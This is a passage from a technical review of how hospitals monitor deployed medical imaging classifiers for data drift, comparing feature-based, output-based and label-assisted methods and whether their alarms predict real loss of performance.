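The third experiment came closest to testing the combination of outputs and autoencoder features. It added children's X-rays that had no metadata, so the score relied only on the features and the predicted probabilities, and it fell sharply. But the developers did not report the two parts separately, so the features may have contributed a lot to the drop or almost nothing.

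The plain average may have performed poorly because the autoencoder features dominated it. If each feature counted as one term, the 128 features made up 85% of the terms, alongside ten probabilities and about 13 metadata fields. In the successor system, Merkow and colleagues gave the metadata, image features and outputs one-third of the weight each. They replaced the statistical tests with distances, mainly the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the smallest average distance the points in one sample would have to move to match the other.

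They set the alarm threshold before looking at any drift. On data without drift, the score has a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of at most about 1. For any such distribution, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of reaching a value $T$:

$$P(\text{score}\ge T)\le\frac{1}{1+T^2}.$$

A threshold of 10 keeps the false alarm rate below 1% per window, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the scores were normally distributed, a threshold of only 2.3 would be enough. The guarantee depends on a good estimate of ordinary variation, but the three-month reference period held only about three non-overlapping 30-day windows, all from the same season.

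Such a high threshold makes the combined score insensitive to a shift in just one signal. If the image features change while the outputs and metadata stay at their usual level, the feature distance must rise by 30 standard deviations before the average reaches 10. A hospital that adds features to detect shifts that don't appear in the outputs should therefore also set a separate threshold for the features.

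In the Massachusetts General data, the score gave no alarm before the state declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. It missed 27 of the 479 windows after that date, and the pattern of misses implies that it first reached 10 about 27 days after the declaration. With shorter windows, the score would react sooner but vary more.

After a lasting change, the hospital has to check the classifier and choose a new reference period. Merkow and colleagues did this in January 2021, using X-rays from the previous three months, and the score returned to its normal range. Although the monitoring itself runs without labels, the hospital needs some at the start and after each recalibration, because the system uses AUROC to weight individual metadata fields.

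### Training a classifier for each comparison

The main alternative to a fixed encoder is a domain classifier. The monitor trains it on part of the reference and target samples to tell them apart, then applies it to the rest. If the classifier's average score differs between the two held-out groups by more than chance would explain, the distributions differ. The classifier doesn't need disease labels, and it can learn whatever feature best reveals the current shift.

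Koch and colleagues compared this approach with two others on 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients in California. One ran KS tests on the outputs of a diabetic retinopathy classifier, and the other used MMD with a kernel learned by a neural network. They simulated shifts by restricting the target sample to one group, such as patients with other eye diseases or images of merely adequate quality.

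The domain classifier performed best overall. With 500 training and 500 test images from each distribution, it always detected the changes in image quality and in other eye diseases. The output tests did equally well on other eye diseases, even with 100 test images, probably because those diseases affected the predictions. These tests also needed no training images from the target distribution.

A change in the sex mix was much harder to detect. Only the domain classifier detected a change from a mixed population to all women, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. With 1,000, its detection rate was no higher than its false alarm rate. At 143 images a day, collecting 30,000 target images would take about seven months. This method may therefore take longest to detect the slow changes that people are least likely to notice.

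Detection also depended on the network and the image size. With 1,000 training images and 100 test images, the domain classifier detected the quality shift 81% of the time. Reducing the images from 512 to 96 pixels on each side lowered this to 45%, and replacing the network with a shallow one lowered it to 6%.

A domain classifier learns the difference between two specific samples, so the monitor has to train a new one for each comparison. An old one can still give a valid test, but it may miss a new kind of change. Weekly monitoring therefore requires 52 training runs a year. A fixed autoencoder avoids this repeated training and leaves all the target images available for the test. Koch and colleagues did not include one, so their results do not show how much sensitivity a hospital would lose by choosing it.

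### What hospitals monitor now

Many hospitals have much simpler monitoring than any of these systems. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), ten participants were not monitoring their AI at all, often because their projects were still at an early stage. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes current practice as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback and occasional audits.

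Mayo Clinic runs one of the more detailed live monitoring systems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 radiology algorithms there that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images instead of classifying diseases. The team uses control charts and KS tests on scanner settings and patient demographics, and gets an alert whenever a new scanner model appears. The paper does not mention learned image features.

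Monitoring both outputs and features would have missed some of the faults they found. After someone changed the description attached to the scans, the software stopped sending them to one brain-imaging algorithm, and its weekly runs fell to zero. A prostate algorithm stopped receiving images after a change to the computer systems. A drift detector would have had no images to test in either case, but a simple count of runs revealed both problems.

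Checking the metadata can also reveal a new scanner. It takes fewer resources than using an autoencoder and identifies the cause directly. Autoencoder features are therefore most useful for changes that are missing from the metadata or recorded incorrectly, such as a deteriorating detector in the scanner.

### Investigating the alarms

Each alarm takes staff time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* lists the original developer, healthcare providers, IT staff and statisticians among those who should help find the cause. Under the European rules that Koch and colleagues describe, the manufacturer would also have to assess the possible consequences, update its analysis of benefits and risks, and document the result, even if the shift needed no correction.

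A feature alarm can take longer to explain than an output alarm. A change in the predicted probability of one disease gives investigators a place to start, but an autoencoder feature usually has no medical name. Zamzmi and colleagues caution that even their alarm for children's X-rays did not prove that age was the cause, because the images also came from a different hospital and might have been taken with a different technique.

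Badea and colleagues suggest limiting the work by responding differently to each signal. If the features change but the outputs do not, staff should check the scanner settings, preprocessing and image source, and keep using the classifier. They would need further evidence to retune or withdraw it, such as a change in the outputs or newly available labels.

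## Does a more sensitive alarm give better warning of harm?

A more sensitive alarm detects more changes in the data, but it has not reliably given better warning of worse predictions. In experiments on altered chest X-rays, the feature signal that raised the most alarms was a poor guide to one common measure of harm but a fairly good guide to two others.

### Change, relevance and harm

Badea and colleagues separate three properties of a shift. The data may have changed, the change may affect the classifier's outputs, and a stated performance measure may have worsened. One can occur without the others:

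| Event | Do the inputs or features change? | Do the outputs change? | Does performance worsen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inert change to the features | Yes | No | No |
| Every logit rises by the same amount | Yes | Yes | Depends on the measure |
| The correct diagnosis for the same image changes | No | No | Usually |

The middle row shows that whether a change counts as harm depends on the measure. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, which is 1 for a patient with the finding and 0 for a patient without it. Raising all five logits equally worsened the Brier score by up to 0.00135, but AUROC did not change because the patients stayed in the same order. This would not harm a hospital that uses the classifier only to decide which X-rays to read first, but a hospital that shows the probabilities to doctors would be giving them less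 accurate ones.

### Predicting harm without labels

In their main experiment, Badea and colleagues tested whether unlabelled signals could predict how much harm a shift does. They had labels for their altered X-rays, so they could calculate how much each alteration worsened the Brier score on the same 2,000 images. For each signal, they fitted a linear rule to predict this harm from the signal's size, using nine of the ten kinds of alteration in one network. They then tested the rule on the tenth kind in the other network. They repeated this for every kind of alteration, and again with the networks swapped, for a total of 20 tests.

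The baseline ignored the signals and always predicted the average harm of the nine training kinds.

| Signal | Average error in predicted harm | Tests in which it beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean probabilities | 0.0068 | 18 of 20 |
| Change in mean logits | 0.0104 | 16 of 20 |
| MMD on probabilities | 0.0126 | 14 of 20 |
| MMD on logits | 0.0131 | 13 of 20 |
| Baseline | 0.0148 | |
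| Change in mean features | 0.0153 | 17 of 20 |
| MMD on features | 0.0164 | 14 of 20 |

The Brier score on unaltered images was 0.056, so the baseline's error was about a quarter of that and the best signal's error about an eighth. Three signals beat both this baseline and a second one based on alteration strength, after correction for multiple comparisons. All three came from the outputs: the change in mean probabilities, the change in mean logits, and MMD on probabilities.

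The change in mean features beat the baseline in 17 of the 20 tests but had a slightly larger average error, so it must have been badly wrong in some of the other three. A hospital could not know in advance whether its next data shift would produce such an error.

Making the feature test more sensitive did not give better warning of harm. Keeping 256 principal components instead of 16 raised the alarm rate from 92% to 98%, but the prediction error for the change in mean features also rose, from 0.96 times the baseline's error to 1.36 times.

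Some of the detected changes reduced the calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. This error fell in 22 of the 60 comparisons. The feature test missed only two of the 60, so it raised an alarm for at least 20 of these improvements.

### Why the best signal depends on the measure

The probabilities had a built-in advantage in predicting the Brier score, which is itself calculated from them. Suppose that an alteration changes a patient's predicted probability from $p$ to $p+\Delta$, and let $y$ be the true label. The squared error then changes by

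$$(p+\Delta-y)^2-(p-y)^2=\Delta^2+2\Delta(p-y).$$

If every patient's probability rises by the same amount $\Delta$ and the average prediction was correct beforehand, the last term averages to zero and the Brier score rises by exactly $\Delta^2$. For example, adding 0.1 to every probability raises the score by 0.01, regardless of which patients are sick.

The link is only partial because the last term depends on the labels. If probabilities rise for sick patients and fall for healthy ones, that term is negative and the score can improve. Without labels, a detector cannot distinguish this from a harmful change of the same size.

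The signals ranked differently on other measures. The next table gives each signal's prediction error divided by the baseline's, so values below 1 are better. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged patients who have a finding) and recall (the share of patients with the finding who are flagged).

| Signal | Brier score | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean probabilities | 0.459 | 1.630 | 1.740 |
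| MMD on probabilities | 0.850 | 0.585 | 0.748 |
| MMD on logits | 0.884 | 0.586 | 0.768 |
| Change in mean features | 1.038 | 0.603 | 0.679 |
| MMD on features | 1.112 | 0.570 | 0.609 |

MMD on features had the highest AUROC and F1 of all the signals. However, its AUROC was only slightly higher than that of MMD on probabilities, 0.585 against 0.570. Most of the reversal occurred because the mean-probability signal failed. The features had a clearer lead in F1, but neither difference was tested for statistical significance.

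A feature signal can also predict harm without measuring its cause. Badea and colleagues split the average feature change into a part that affects the five outputs and an inert part that cannot. The inert part predicted the loss in AUROC slightly better, with 0.66 times the baseline's error compared with 0.72 for the other part. The inert part cannot have caused the loss, but stronger image alterations increase both parts. In a hospital, a new scanner might cause a large inert change and no harm, so a rule learned from blurred and darkened images would give a false warning.

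In the two newer networks, the feature signals beat the baseline for the Brier score, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, but the change in mean probabilities was still the best signal, at 0.40. This part of the study was exploratory, and the harms were small, with median increases in the Brier score of 0.0006 and 0.0004.

All these features came from the classifiers' own encoders, and an autoencoder's might follow harm less closely.

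### Two hospitals with different scanners

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) compared two natural shifts in pathology images, and the larger one did no harm. The study tested PathGen-CLIP, which matches tissue images with written descriptions, on classifying images as tumour or normal. The reference images came from three hospitals with the same make of scanner, and the shifted images came from two others, with Hamamatsu and Philips scanners.

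The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each new site and measured how far the model's 512 image features had moved. One measure was the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. They divided each distance by its usual value for batches from the reference hospitals.

They also measured the model's confidence. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a tumour in image $i$, the confidence of a batch is

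$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert p_i-0.5\rvert .$$

Predictions of 0.47 and 0.53 give a confidence of 0.06, while predictions of 0.10 and 0.90 give 0.80.

| | Hamamatsu site | Philips site |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to ordinary variation | About 130 times | About 270 times |
| Change in confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |

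A monitor that used distance to measure harm would have ranked the sites in the wrong order. Confidence moved in the right direction at both sites, and a version based on entropy, another measure of uncertainty, showed the same pattern.

An ordinary output-based drift detector would probably also have raised an alarm at both sites, because confidence changed at the harmless site too. With 5,000 images, a rise of 0.09 is far larger than chance variation. The direction of the change was the useful information, but a two-sample test ignores it.

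The result is less certain than it looks because all 20 batches came from the same two sites, which gives only two independent examples of a shift. A signal that moved up or down at random would match the direction of both changes in AUROC one time in four. The sizes of the changes did not match well, since the smaller change in confidence came with the much larger change in AUROC.

Every batch was also half tumour and half normal. If a model is more confident about normal tissue, a fall in the share of tumours could raise its average confidence without making it better at telling the two apart.

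A model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar images, and its confidence then gives no warning of the errors. Roschewitz (2023), in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, explains that a classifier's probabilities can reflect overlap between classes but poorly reflect how unfamiliar an input is. Features may help because an image can get a probability near 1 even when it is far from anything in the training data.

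### When is a sensitive alarm worth having?

Sensitive alarms can prompt an investigation before the labels arrive, and they can reveal changes that an average score hides. Suppose a classifier is right for 70% of patients in one group and 92% of everyone else. If the group's share doubles from 5% to 10%, overall accuracy falls by only 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy measured on 1,000 labelled images varies by about that much by chance, so an accuracy check could easily miss the drop. A feature test might detect the change in the patient mix and prompt the hospital to check each group separately.

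The measured outcome can also be the wrong one. At Trillium, the average AUROC stayed flat during the first wave of COVID-19, but the labels had no category for the new disease.

The disadvantage of a more sensitive monitor is that it also gives more alarms for harmless shifts. Even a large, real shift may do no harm, as with the rotated objects in *Failing Loudly*. For example, 100 monitoring periods might include 80 with no shift, 16 with a harmless shift and 4 with a harmful one. An output-based monitor with a 5% false alarm rate might detect half of the harmless shifts and three of the harmful ones, giving 15 alarms, three of them for harm. A more sensitive monitor that has the same false alarm rate and detects every shift would give 24 alarms, four of them for harm. Staff would investigate nine more alarms to find one more harmful shift.

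This could be a good trade if a missed shift would injure patients. But people who repeatedly find nothing wrong may stop investigating alarms properly (*alarm fatigue*), which would waste the extra sensitivity.

The harm also depends on the kind of shift. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulates how images would change with a different scanner or a different recorded sex, then measures the effect on a classifier. In its chest X-ray tests, demographic shifts changed performance less than scanner shifts did, and less predictably. Self-supervised features had their greatest advantage over outputs in detecting changes in patients' sex, so many of the extra detections may be of less harmful shifts.

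Simulation could help a hospital decide what to do after it identifies the change. Across models and shifts, the simulated changes in performance had a correlation of 0.93 with the real ones, compared with 0.30 for the best existing method tested. Agreement on rank order was weaker, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Estimating performance from confidence

Some methods estimate performance directly instead of testing for drift. If a classifier's probabilities are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 predictions with 90% confidence should be correct. The classifier's average confidence on new images is then an estimate of its accuracy on them.

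*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) extended such methods to estimate the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. One of its methods uses labelled validation data to set a confidence threshold for positive predictions, so that the share of these predictions above the threshold equals the share that are correct. On new data, the share of positive predictions above the same threshold is the estimate of the share that are correct. A second threshold does the same for negative predictions.

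The methods were tested on three large chest X-ray collections. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection, and by about 5 points on the other two.

Simulated shifts revealed more serious problems. In one experiment, the researchers added white bars to X-rays so that the bars usually indicated fluid around the lungs, and the classifier learned to rely on them. They then increased the share of images that broke this pattern. Estimated performance fell less than actual performance, so the classifier looked safer than it was.

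All the methods also performed poorly when prevalence changed. In the earlier pneumonia example, a fall in prevalence from 30% to 10% lowers the probability that a flagged patient is sick from 0.77 to 0.47. A classifier that gives every flagged patient a score of 0.77 will continue to give that score, so a performance estimate based on confidence will not change. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend combining performance estimates with tests that detect and identify shifts.

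*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tabular data that adapts its performance estimate to the new inputs. The method is designed for covariate shift, but inputs alone cannot confirm that a shift is of this kind.

### Tests that look for harm without labels

Another approach is to raise an alarm only when errors seem to be increasing. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict how wrong the first one will be on each input. The second model only needs to pick out inputs that are likely to have large errors. The method uses labelled data to choose a cut-off that finds as many of these inputs as possible while limiting wrong selections, usually to a fifth of all inputs selected.

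For example, suppose the second model selects 20% of the validation inputs, made up of 16% that have large errors and 4% that do not. In use, it later selects 30%. If wrong selections still make up at most 4% of all inputs, at least 26% have large errors, compared with the 16% it correctly selected in validation. The monitor raises an alarm when such a rise is too large to be chance. Its statistical limits remain valid however often it checks, so false alarms do not add up over the years as they do with repeated ordinary tests.

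The method depends on wrong selections not becoming more common. A new scanner could break this assumption by making many easy images look difficult to the second model. Amoukou and colleagues report only small violations in realistic settings.

In tests on four tabular datasets with simulated shifts, the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. The method worked even though the second model was not very accurate, explaining at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors. On census data from different US states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms.

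Badea and colleagues adapted part of this method to chest X-rays, but the adapted version did not predict Brier harm better than the baseline. Their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in errors, and they caution that the experiment was not a fair test.

Other detectors measure disagreement. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called CALD for models that make predictions from tables of examples. CALD briefly retrains the last part of a copy of the model to contradict the original's predictions on the new data while staying correct on a small labelled set from normal conditions. If the new data resemble the old, these goals conflict and the error on the labelled set stays high. If the new data are unfamiliar, the copy can meet both goals and the error ends up lower, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm.

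Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and handled harmless ones better overall. However, its guaranteed limit on false alarms applies only when the inputs have not changed, so it does not cover harmless shifts. The proof that harmful data give a lower error applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen and colleagues checked it. They also used known shifted data to choose a setting for their main comparison, so the results may be better than a hospital could achieve.

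### What a few labels add

Some labels make the problem much easier. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, run one monitor on the inputs alone and another on inputs with their true labels. When the inputs shift, the second monitor gives more weight to the reference examples that resemble the new data and checks whether the model's errors are still as expected. The pair of results suggests a cause:

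- If only the input monitor reacts, the shift is probably harmless.
- If both react, the inputs have changed too much for reweighting to correct.
- If only the labelled monitor reacts, the relation between inputs and labels has probably changed.

In a test on medical spending data, a simulated shift did not make the model's prediction intervals less reliable. A standard monitor still raised an alarm, but the WATCH monitor did not. When the relation between inputs and labels changed instead, WATCH needed an average of 116 new cases to detect it, compared with 537 for a method that tracked errors directly. However, WATCH needs a label for each case it tests, so in a hospital it could not test a case until the diagnosis arrived.

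*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a deployed model's error rate using only a small labelled sample. Another model labels the remaining inputs, and the true labels are used to correct the resulting estimate. Suppose that the artificial labels give an error rate of 8% on 1,000 unlabelled X-rays. On 100 labelled X-rays, they give 7%, but the true rate is 12%. The estimate for the labelled X-rays is 5 points too low, so the corrected estimate for the unlabelled ones is $8\%+5\%=13\%$.

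This estimate is right on average even if the artificial labels are poor, although poor labels make it less precise. The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of shift and any quality of labelling model, but the labelled cases must be a random sample of the new data. If a hospital labels only the X-rays that doctors found puzzling, it will overestimate the error rate.

A hospital could use a feature alarm to decide when to pay for a random sample of labelled images. If a classifier's accuracy was known to be 90%, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 70 images to detect a fall to 80% four times in five. Detecting a fall to 88% equally often would take about 1,500.
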